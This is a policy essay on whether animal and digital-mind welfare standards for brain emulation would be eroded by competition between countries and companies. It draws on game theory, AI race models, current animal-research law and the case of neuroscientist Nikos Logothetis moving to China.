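# Would Welfare Rules for Brain Emulation Survive Competition Between Countries and Companies?

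## What brain emulation is, and what welfare rules for it would cover

Brain emulation is the attempt to copy a particular brain into software closely enough that the copy works the same way internally as the original. Researchers record a brain's activity, map its wiring and build a computer model from both, which is called an emulation when it runs. Nobody has yet made one that neuroscientists accept as a faithful copy of an animal. A good enough copy of an animal's brain might be able to suffer, which is a reason to adopt welfare standards. These are legal or voluntary rules that limit how anyone may treat an emulation or an animal used to build one. But software is easy to move across borders, so if one country adopts such standards, the work might then move to a country or company without them.

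*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the main recent survey of the field, separates emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means. An emulation matches them by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The distinction also matters for pain, because a program can print "that hurts" without feeling anything, but if a mouse's pain consists of certain processes in its brain, an accurate emulation of the mouse runs those processes.

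### Four stages, and what each could harm

The work starts with a living animal. Researchers insert electrodes into its brain, or make its neurons fluoresce and watch them through a microscope, often with the animal's head clamped in place. They also switch chosen neurons on and off with light to see what happens. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. In mice the record is around a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain. Any victim at this stage would be an ordinary laboratory animal. A determined laboratory can move this stage abroad, but moving the animals, microscopes and people with surgical skills takes time and money.

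Scanning comes next, and it destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The welfare question at this stage is how the animal lived and died, since the preserved tissue cannot feel.

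Emulating a human brain puts the donor at risk. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, which reports the views of Anders Sandberg, then a philosopher at Oxford, describes the procedure as equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Countries already differ on whether assisted suicide is legal, so a developer with a dying volunteer might be able to choose between jurisdictions from the start.

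Scanning is partly tied to a place. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites an estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that mapping a whole mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. But a laboratory can ship brain tissue once it is chemically preserved. The same estimate adds $7–21 billion for human proofreading, which is desk work that needs only the image files.

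The third stage, building the model, happens entirely on a computer. Modellers choose how much detail to give each neuron, then adjust the model until its activity matches the recordings. This stage uses no animals directly, but every mismatch creates demand for more recordings from them. Adjusting the model also involves running many faulty versions of it. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who compares the first conscious machines to infants deliberately engineered with mental deficits, with no representative on any ethics committee. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that their makers would have a duty to look after. This stage is easy to move because it consists of data and code. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*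 notes that the code for one model of the whole fly brain is already public.

Once someone runs the model, the emulation itself could be harmed. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Sandberg's warning that an emulation's mental states can be "erased or changed by anybody with access to the system". The emulation's owner could also copy it without its knowledge.

Running an emulation is the easiest stage to move to another country. A single graphics processor can handle an insect-sized nervous system, and TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reported that developers were using a new fly map to play the video game Doom soon after the map's release in September 2026. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse emulation would need 1–2 terabytes of memory. The largest single processor they consider holds 288 gigabytes, so four to seven would provide enough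 memory, and any company can rent that many in most countries. A human brain would need one to three petabytes, or several thousand processors, which limits the choice to places with large data centres, though there are many of these.

### How far the field has got

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and no more than about 5,000 if one counts overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software. The field is so small that a single laboratory changing country could take a noticeable share of the world's effort with it.

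Cost has held the field back as much as anything, and it is falling. Mapping cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original *C. elegans* connectome and costs roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the figure heading towards $1 by 2030 and gives budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. Those budgets work out at about $14 per neuron for the mouse, which has 70 million neurons, and a little over $1 for the human, who has 86 billion. At $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion, and probably more, since mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. A government programme or a well-funded company could afford $1 billion. The survey recommends that start-ups and purpose-built research organisations take on the large engineering tasks alongside universities.

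Forecasts differ widely. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder. That looks very optimistic, because the largest piece of mouse brain anyone had densely reconstructed by the time of the 2025 survey was one cubic millimetre, out of more than 400.

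Eon also made the closest thing to an emulated animal that the public has seen. In March 2026 it released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks, stops to groom off imaginary dust, and feeds. Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*.

The brain model behind the video is based on the connectome of an adult fly, which has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Each model neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. It adds up incoming signals, gradually loses the charge they leave, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The connections never change, so the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories, as Andregg acknowledged.

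Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the model drives a body. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "turn". A real fly has over a thousand of these neurons. Controllers already trained to imitate a walking fly move the legs, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop begins again.

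Most of the objections concern those controllers. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command into coordinated steps, and Eon's model has none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that replacing the connectome with a three-line script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which is itself part of the emulation movement, makes the same objection. It argues that a body model this capable turns almost any signal into plausible behaviour, so the only real test is whether activity inside the model matches activity inside a living fly.

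Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combined system to walk, as The Transmitter describes in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The parallel with Eon's fly is loose. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, as Brunton's team did, but Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and brain-to-body links that its staff set by hand. Still, a model of a worm's nervous system can make a virtual fly's body walk, so walking is weak evidence that a system reproduces a fly's brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the company's system is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

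The fly model seems to fall short of even a lesser kind of emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the survey's companion site, sets the minimum at nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a diversity of cell types, and activity at the speed of real neural firing. (Shiu, a co-author, declares a shareholding in Eon.) The model meets most of these criteria but seems to lack enough cell types, since it sorts neurons only into excitatory and inhibitory. A welfare standard needs a definition of the systems it covers, and at present each developer chooses its own label.

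### Why welfare comes into it

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014) is the usual starting point. It holds that the moral status of an emulated animal is uncertain, and proposes a "principle of analogy", under which people should treat an emulation as they ought to treat the animal it copies. Nobody can prove that software suffers, or that it doesn't. But an emulation by definition reproduces the animal's internal causal structure, so if that structure gives rise to pain, the emulation feels pain too. Taking unnecessary care is a smaller mistake than being needlessly cruel. Sandberg therefore recommended, in an interview with Live Science, assuming that an emulated animal may be as sentient as the real one, and either giving it virtual painkillers or leaving the pain system out of the model.

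The principle is attractive to regulators because the rules already exist. An emulated mouse would be treated under the rules for mice. But any gaps in those rules would carry over too, so where the law doesn't protect flies, emulated flies would have no protection either. Some of what can happen to an emulation also has no counterpart in animals, such as being restored from the previous day's backup or having a thousand copies run overnight.

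Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, offers a test that depends less on existing law. A system is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of feeling that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if that evidence is rich enough to let people design precautions. Birch counts adult insects as candidates and places nematode worms a step lower, as priorities for investigation. Birch also names emulations of animal brains as systems that might be sentient without being impressively intelligent. Any company whose work carries even a small risk of creating an artificial sentience candidate should, Birch proposes, need a licence, conditional on a code of practice that includes transparency. Metzinger would go further and, as Chomanski reports, favours an outright ban on research into artificial consciousness.

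Welfare rules for emulations may be unnecessary if software cannot feel anything. Chomanski summarises the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's reasons for doubting that it can. To expect an emulation to be conscious, one must assume that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. It might depend instead on the particular hardware of neurons, such as how they convert signals between electrical and chemical form. In that case, a model that copies only wiring and firing would not be conscious. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* outlines a stronger argument by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, that consciousness is a property of living systems and not of computation.

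Nobody is close to settling this, and the disagreement directly affects competition between countries. When a factory pollutes a river, dead fish make the harm hard to deny, but a government that declines to protect emulations can cite respectable philosophers and neuroscientists, and may well believe them. A permissive jurisdiction (one with weaker welfare standards for the work, or none) therefore need not see itself as trading welfare for investment.

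### The law as it stands

Existing law protects some of the animals that researchers use to build emulations. The European Union's Directive 2010/63 covers live vertebrates, including larvae that feed independently, and live cephalopods such as octopuses. It therefore covers mice, as well as zebrafish larvae from about five days old, roughly the age at which emulation researchers study them. It does not cover fruit flies or roundworms, the animals whose emulation is furthest along. A laboratory needs authorisation before it starts a project using covered animals, whoever funds it.

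American rules have more gaps. The Animal Welfare Act covers warm-blooded animals used in research but excludes birds, rats and mice bred for that purpose. It also excludes zebrafish, which are cold-blooded. A separate US Public Health Service policy protects all live vertebrates, but it applies to institutions that take the Service's money. A company that records from mice using only its investors' funds can fall outside both, so it has no need to go abroad to find weaker rules.

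Neither the Directive nor the Act covers a running emulation, because it is not a live animal under either law. The Directive requires laboratories to use a method without live animals wherever a scientifically satisfactory one exists. A good emulated mouse would therefore count as a humane replacement for a real one, and the law would encourage its use in experiments too painful to justify on a live mouse. The most heavily regulated stage is thus the one that is hardest to move, while no welfare law covers running the emulation, which needs only rented processors.

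Several American states have legislated in the opposite direction. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws barring legal personhood for artificial intelligence, animals and natural features. An Ohio bill of 2025, House Bill 469, would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient as a matter of law. State legislatures take up this subject often, so this list will date quickly.

Denying AI legal personhood leaves room for welfare rules, since animals are not legal persons in Idaho or Utah either and cruelty to them is still a crime. A declaration that AI is not sentient, however, removes the basis for such rules. No court seems to have considered whether "AI" in these provisions includes an emulated mouse.

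### Three fears

People worry that regulatory arbitrage and a race to the bottom could weaken welfare rules for brain emulation. Regulatory arbitrage is placing an activity where the rules are weakest to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. In a race to the bottom, governments or developers each lower their standards because others have done so or may do so, and all end up with lower standards than they would have agreed on together. Discussions often treat the two as the same thing.

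A strict welfare rule may push work abroad. If one country forbids an experiment, a laboratory in a more permissive country may perform it. The important quantity is leakage, the share of the restricted activity that moves elsewhere instead of stopping or complying. A rule can still help when leakage is high, because emulations in the work that stays are treated better. It does net harm only if emulations in the displaced work are treated so much worse than before that the harm outweighs the gain at home.

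Another is that governments lower their standards, which can happen without any company leaving. A company's threat to leave may be enough, or a minister's guess that it would. No government yet has a welfare standard for emulations, so the damage would be a law that never gets written, which is difficult to detect.

The third is that developers cut corners without relocating. A company may drop a voluntary safeguard that takes computing time because a rival under the same law has dropped it. Keeping every laboratory inside the country would not prevent this, nor would a treaty that left the safeguard voluntary.

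Chomanski concludes that a competitive framework with many centres of authority is more likely to protect emulations than a single central one. This argument has some merit, since a central authority that is wrong about sentience would apply its mistake everywhere. But competition between jurisdictions protects people partly because they can leave a bad one, whereas an emulation can't move unless its owner moves it.

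## When theory predicts that welfare standards will be competed down

### When a laboratory leaves

A laboratory has a financial reason to leave a strict country when complying with the rules there would cost more than moving. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, describes factories making this comparison when they choose between American states with different pollution rules. A laboratory also has to count what it can't take along, such as trained staff, public grants, reputation and customers. It gains by moving only if

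C > M + V

where C is what it would save on compliance, M is the cost of the move and V is the value of what it leaves behind.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory records from the brains of living mice and a new welfare standard would cost it $500,000 a year, or $5 million over ten years. If the laboratory moved to avoid the standard, it would spend $3 million on shipping its microscopes and building a new animal house. It would also lose a $4 million public grant and some of its surgeons. The laboratory stays because leaving would cost at least $7 million, which is more than the cost of meeting the standard.

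A company that only runs models might spend $10 million a year on rented processors and face the same $500,000 a year in extra costs. Its engineers could transfer the files to a data centre in another country for perhaps $100,000. The staff, investors and customers would stay where they are, so V is close to zero, and the move would pay for itself in under three months. The company would escape the standard only if the law applies to the processors rather than to the company that rents them.

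A country can still require a lot without driving anyone out. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that AI developers save the final state of their most advanced systems, so that someone could revive them later, and spend perhaps 0.1 per cent of the running budget on storage. For the company above, that is $10,000 a year, and moving to avoid it would take ten years to pay off. But complying with a ban means losing the whole value of the forbidden experiment, which could be enough to make even the mouse laboratory move. So far, the statistics on how much activity moves in practice come from other industries.

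Governments are badly placed to make this calculation, since the company knows its own M and V and gains by making them sound small.

### Two games between governments

Suppose two countries each choose between a strict and a lax welfare standard. Both want emulations to be protected, but each wants even more to attract the other's laboratories. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with country A's number first.

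| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being strict and 2 by being lax. So A does better by being lax whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both end up lax and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both being strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) defines only by the order of the payoffs: cheating (here, being lax) alone is best, then cooperating (being strict) together, then cheating together, and cooperating alone is worst.

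The countries need enforcement as well as a promise, since A still gains by breaking its word when B keeps to the agreement. If a treaty body could fine a lax country more than 1 on this scale, being strict would be the better choice whatever the other country did.

Now suppose that each country cares more about protecting emulations than about gaining laboratories, but doesn't want to lose its own laboratories for nothing.

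| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A is lax** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by matching B, whether B is strict or lax. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2004) treats the story as a model of the social contract. Neither country wants to be lax if it is sure the other will be strict, so they need only assurance, such as published laws and some way to see that officials apply them.

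How much assurance A needs depends on the payoffs. If A thinks that B will be strict with probability p, A's expected payoff is 1 + 3p from being strict and 2 + p from being lax, so A should be strict if p is above one half. In Skyrms's version, the hunter needs to be more than 75 per cent sure. Enough assurance is harder to get with more players. If the work would flow to any single lax country, and A has ten possible rivals who decide independently, A must be about 93 per cent sure that each one will be strict to be even 50 per cent sure that they all will.

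Repeating the first game can turn it into the second. In Skyrms's example, players meet again with probability 0.6, and each can follow the rule of cooperating until the other cheats and never afterwards. A player who cheats then gets one good round followed by a run of bad ones. With the payoffs in the first table, if the chance of another round is at least one half, a player whose partner follows this rule does best by following it too. But each country must be able to see when the other cheats, and later rounds must matter. A government that expects the first good human emulation to settle who leads for decades has little reason to worry about what its partners do afterwards.

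The second table probably fits emulation better at present, at least for countries whose voters care about the subject. The field is so small that a country with lax rules could gain very little by attracting researchers from elsewhere. That would change if emulations became valuable, and the first table might then fit a government better even if its view of their welfare stayed the same.

But some governments may give no weight to the welfare of emulations. Such a government would most like to be lax while others are strict, and next best would like everyone to be lax, because welfare rules cost money and achieve nothing it wants. Two such governments both end up lax, and neither regrets it. Strictly speaking, this isn't a race to the bottom, because they would not have agreed on any higher standard. Neither would gain from the kind of treaty that can resolve a prisoner's dilemma.

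### Why some economists expect no race

Revesz (1997) argues in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* that the race to the bottom is a poor general theory even for pollution. He asks why competition between states selling the right to locate a factory should be harmful if competition between sellers of ordinary goods is healthy.

The argument relies on Oates and Schwab's model in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, in which local governments compete for investment by setting a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. Investors can move their money anywhere, but workers cannot move. New investment raises both wages and pollution. If a government taxes capital beyond the cost of the public services that capital uses, residents lose more in wages than the government collects, so governments set no tax above that cost. Each government then tightens its pollution limit until slightly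 cleaner air would cost residents more in wages than it is worth to them. Competition therefore leads each place to the standard that is best for its residents, and a national minimum could only make them worse off.

Oates and Schwab find that this good result fails where residents differ among themselves or where governments tax capital for revenue. Governments that tax capital relax pollution limits too far, because each new factory also brings in tax. Revesz replies that errors in the other direction are just as possible. For example, a government that subsidises factories has a reason to set limits that are too strict.

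Even competition that worked perfectly for voters could leave welfare standards for emulations far too low. In the model, the people who earn the wages also breathe the air, so they can weigh one against the other. An emulated mouse bears the harm but earns nothing and has no vote, so its suffering affects the standard only as much as human residents care about it. If residents would give up at most $1 million a year in wages to spare emulated mice, the standard will reflect only that much concern, however much the mice suffer.

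Revesz does accept one argument for central rules: pollution crosses borders, and states often can't bargain over it. Moral concern crosses borders too. Someone who minds that emulated mice suffer is unlikely to mind less because the processors are abroad, so one country's lax rules leave people in other countries worse off by their own standards. Counting their distress as a cross-border harm, like pollution, is contestable, but without this or a similar assumption the economic case for an international standard is weak.

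Revesz also objects that if a federal law stops states from competing through pollution rules, they may compete through worker safety rules instead. Similarly, a treaty that covered only running emulations could lead countries to relax their rules on recording from live animals, which is a reason for a treaty to cover every stage of the work. If the competition moved to tax rates, people concerned with emulations could accept it.

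Swire, who disagrees with Revesz about pollution, treats whether competition makes rules laxer and whether the result is worse as separate questions. If emulations can't feel anything, competition that removes welfare rules for them does some good. Swire's main objection to the economic models is that they assume officials can measure every cost and benefit and will then do what citizens want. With emulations, officials would have a company's figure for what a rule costs but no measure of the suffering it prevents.

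Swire also mentions child labour in the United States, which is a closer parallel than pollution because the children had no vote. States did pass laws to protect them, largely on moral grounds. But northern states held back because they feared factories would move south, where child labour was still legal. A federal minimum standard, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941, ended the problem. So voters may protect a group that can't vote, but competition may still slow them down. Unlike American states, countries have no government above them to set a minimum standard.

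### Races between developers

Developers can compete standards down even if governments play no part. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can move faster by skimping on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the model when discussing how racing takes time and money away from safety research.

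- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability counts compared with cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

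Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the prize exists only if the project is safe. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, which gives

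s = µ/(en)

or full safety if µ is at least en. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and µ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the five cared half as much about losing, it would fall to 60 per cent.

More information tends to raise the risk. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up, so it sets its safety at the gap between them divided by e, which is almost zero when the race is close. For the two bitter rivals, the average risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. Adding teams can then lower the risk where capability matters a lot, because a weak team becomes unlikely to win.

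The risk of suffering from the disaster themselves restrains the teams throughout. Newer models keep this feature. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), research by any firm adds to a danger that all of them share. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development earns more than safe development in every round, and the only deterrent is a growing chance that the company loses all its winnings at the end. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) even argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, using a model in which they collect a payoff only if the race ends safely.

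A developer that mistreats an emulation runs no such risk. Let s now stand for how well the winner treats its emulations, and suppose that the winner collects the prize whatever the value of s. On the scale where success is worth 1, let w be how much a developer minds if the winner's emulations have no protection, whoever wins. Cutting protection by ε still raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is now worth e, so the developer gains εe/µ. Its expected loss from the worse treatment of emulations is εw/n. Developers therefore protect emulations fully if w is at least en/µ, and otherwise not at all.

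With two bitter rivals and µ = 1, each developer would have to mind the mistreatment twice as much as losing the race, and with five rivals, five times as much. If w is zero, nothing offsets the gain from cutting protection, so protection falls to zero however few the rivals and however small the gain.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and merging them, which lowers enmity (e) and the number of teams (n). This would still help when developers care somewhat about emulations, because less concern would be enough for them to protect emulations' welfare. In the original model, a team with no rivals takes full care because it gains nothing by rushing. But a developer who doesn't care about emulations (w = 0) has no reason to spend computing time on their welfare, even without rivals.

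In practice w would seldom be exactly zero. Staff have consciences, customers may object, and a fine has the same effect as concern for welfare. Mistreatment might also make the product worse, since an emulation in constant distress may be a poor model of a healthy animal or a poor worker. Companies would then provide some protection out of self-interest, but only as much as benefits them.

An agreement on welfare requires developers to disclose how they treat their emulations. If they also disclose their progress, they give rivals the information that makes a close race more dangerous in the original model.

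### Whether the most careful should go first

Bostrom and Shulman think the companies, countries or blocs that care most about digital minds should not adopt rules so burdensome that they lose their lead or stop being competitive. They prefer multilateral action. They say this in a single sentence and leave readers to infer the reasoning.

The prediction that welfare standards will be competed down seems to rest first on the premise that strict rules slow down whoever adopts them. That is true of a ban on a promising experiment but hardly of the storage rule. The prediction also assumes that rivals carry on regardless, so that restraint changes who does the work but not how much gets done. This is doubtful for emulation at the moment, because if one leading laboratory gave up an experiment, it might be years before anyone else could do it.

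Another premise is that whoever leads will have the most say over how people treat digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman mention scenarios in which a leading AI developer becomes very powerful and its intentions towards such minds matter a great deal. Making the first human emulation might put a developer in that position, but making the best fly emulation probably wouldn't.

The argument also depends on the concerned developer adopting strict rules once it is ahead, and this looks like the argument's weakest point. A rival will usually be close behind, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close rival leads the front-runner to cut corners. So a developer can put off strict rules indefinitely, even if it sincerely intends to adopt them.

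If all four premises hold, then a rule that binds every competitor is clearly better, since it protects emulations without changing who leads.

One reply is that if every concerned country waits for the others, the multilateral rule will never come, so somebody has to set a precedent. Bostrom and Shulman partly agree. They call for a pilot project that changes a real AI system out of concern for its welfare, even on doubtful philosophical grounds, "to establish a precedent and get the ball rolling". They want the largest AI organisations to put a named person in charge of AI welfare, and they want people to applaud pioneers and not judge early failures too harshly. So their objection is to expensive precedents. In 2023 they also thought it too early to call for government regulation, which left voluntary steps by companies as the most likely source of a precedent.

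The effect of an expensive precedent depends on which game the competitors are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a pioneer that adopts strict rules gets a payoff of 1 while its rivals get 4, which gives them no reason to follow. The pioneer might still change those payoffs by showing that the standard costs less than feared.

Pioneers can have more effect in the stag hunt. Skyrms reports experiments in which people played the game repeatedly with changing partners. Groups that began with enough stag hunters almost always ended up with everyone hunting stag, while groups that began with too few moved toward hunting hare. Every country starts without a welfare standard for emulations. If governments dealt with one another in pairs and had the payoffs in the second table, more than half would need to be strict before strictness became the better choice. One small country would make little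 difference, but the European Union might make a large one because it can legislate for 27 countries at once.

A government could also pass a strict law that takes effect only when certain rivals have passed one. This would set a public precedent without the risk of being the only strict country, and it seems a better answer to Bostrom and Shulman's worry than waiting. But the law would protect no emulations until then, so it would make sense to adopt the cheap rules at once and make only the costly ones conditional.

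### If emulations could move for themselves

The discussion so far has been about governments competing for mobile developers by offering laxer rules. If emulations could move, governments might offer better treatment to attract them.

*A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) provides a standard economic model of how people choose where to live. Each resident moves to the town whose taxes and services, such as good schools or a beach, suit them best. These moves reveal what people want, and a town that serves them badly loses them. The model assumes that residents can move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and live on dividends, so that no job ties them down. It also assumes that one town's services have no effect on its neighbours and that towns below their ideal size try to attract more people.

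Chomanski proposes something similar for human emulations. Chomanski distrusts any single protector, because an emulation with only one would have no one else to turn to if that protector were bad. Officials who license developers or inspect their work are as self-interested as the developers, and they may know too little to help. Chomanski cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments.

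The alternative is to make protection profitable, so that it doesn't depend on kindness. If emulations could earn an income from their work, they would pay for security, and firms would compete to sell it to them. These firms would watch for mistreatment everywhere, because each mistreated emulation is a possible customer, and they might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use. If emulations could also choose their citizenship, countries would compete for their taxes by treating them well.

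The proposal deserves to be taken seriously because it addresses a failure that most regulatory schemes don't. But animals will probably be emulated before humans, and as Chomanski recognises, the proposal probably won't work for emulated animals. A mouse can't tell anyone which agency it prefers, sign a contract or apply for citizenship.

Chomanski suggests letting people with legal standing sue on behalf of a mistreated emulation and keep part of the damages. The threat of a lawsuit would deter developers from mistreating emulations, and the money would pay people to look for abuse. But those people would then have a financial interest in abuse occurring, a problem that Chomanski hopes other institutions, such as liability insurers, could limit.

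A lawsuit needs a legal definition of abuse, however, and each jurisdiction writes its own. In a footnote, Chomanski raises the possibility that jurisdictions would narrow the definition to attract research, and admits, "I'm not sure how one could solve this problem." Developers, unlike the emulations, can choose the court, so for animals the proposal faces the same competition to lower standards that it might have avoided.

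An early human emulation would be better placed than a mouse because it could say that it wanted to leave. Moving would be technically easier for it than for residents of Tiebout's towns, because moving means copying files. But it would need its owner's permission, or a law that overrode the owner, and Idaho and Utah already deny legal personhood to AI. It might know only what its owner let it know, and it could run only in a large data centre. Unlike Tiebout's residents, who live on dividends, it would have to earn enough to pay for the hardware it runs on, possibly from the company it wanted to escape. Faulty scanning might also leave some early emulations too damaged to earn anything.

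Copying also makes exit a weaker check on owners. Tiebout's towns try to keep families happy because they lose the families that leave. When an emulation leaves, its owner may keep a copy and go on using it. The emulation that escaped has no easy way to find out, and the one left behind is no better off. Exit would discipline owners only if some authority made sure that they kept no copy, which would require the kind of inspector that Chomanski distrusts. Tiebout, too, thought that services with large effects on neighbouring towns, such as some law enforcement, might need a larger authority.

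Owners could also make emulations that don't want to leave. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is a weak safeguard when developers can engineer it, or when one unusually compliant individual can copy itself to meet demand. Free movement would then appear to work in a country full of contented copies, whatever had happened to the emulations that complained.

The best opportunity to choose an emulation's protections may come before the scan. Chomanski notes that if a person survives the procedure as an emulation, that person could sign a contract with a protection agency beforehand, while still having full legal rights. A donor could insist that the emulation be run in a particular country, with an independent trustee and a limit on copies. But a dying volunteer with only one developer to choose from has little bargaining power, and the contract protects the emulation only to the extent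 that courts enforce it in the country where the developer decides to run the emulation.

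## Research that moved abroad: case histories

No welfare standard for emulations exists yet, so no laboratory has moved to escape one. The closest precedent is brain research on monkeys, some of which has moved from Europe and the United States to China since about 2010. Emulating a primate would begin with the same kind of research.

### Nikos Logothetis

Nikos Logothetis, a neuroscientist who studies perception, ran a department at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany, where his group recorded from electrodes in the brains of macaques. In 2014 an animal-rights group, SOKO Tierschutz, planted a caretaker who secretly filmed about 100 hours in the laboratory over six months, according to The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging*. That September, German television showed some of the footage, including monkeys with metal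 plugs in their skulls and one that vomited, apparently because the electrodes had damaged blood vessels in its brain. About 800 people gathered outside the laboratory, and Logothetis and his family received death threats.

In 2015 he announced that he would stop working with monkeys and turn to rodents. WYPR's *Silencing Science* (2015) quotes a letter in which he blamed a "never-ending stream of abuse from animal activists" and the slow response of scientific organisations. The law had not forced him to stop. DW's *Animal testing at odds with German public opinion* reported that his institute intended to continue monkey experiments without him.

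Early in 2018, prosecutors sought a penalty order against Logothetis and two of his staff, alleging that they had waited too long to put down sick monkeys. A penalty order punishes the accused without a trial unless they object, and Logothetis objected. Within a day of the news, the Max Planck Society, which runs the institute, announced that he would not conduct or supervise animal experiments until the case was over, according to a press digest kept by the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. In their *FENS SfN joint statement on the treatment of Professor Nikos Logothetis* (2018), the main neuroscience societies of Europe and the United States criticised the Max Planck Society's conduct.

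A court in Tübingen closed the case that December. Speaking of Research, which campaigns in favour of animal experiments, calls this a dismissal and adds that inspectors had found no serious violations (*World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China*, 2020). People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which campaigns against them, says the proceedings ended after fines were paid (*German Experimenter Dumps Ethics, Will Test on Live Monkey Brains in China*). Both accounts could be right, since a German court can close a minor case in return for a payment without finding anyone guilty.

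In January 2020 Logothetis announced that he and several colleagues were moving to Shanghai. He would co-direct the new International Center for Primate Brain Research with Mu-ming Poo, one of China's leading neuroscientists.

### Why he went

The Embassy of Good Science's *Outsourcing animal experimentation*, an entry on a research-ethics site, presents the case as an escape from stricter European regulations and public outcry. The outcry clearly mattered, but the regulations seem to have mattered much less. Stefan Treue, a neuroscientist in Göttingen, went on working with monkeys under the same German law. In 2008 the authorities in Bremen refused to renew the licence of Andreas Kreiter, of the University of Bremen. He fought them in court for years, won, and stayed in the city.

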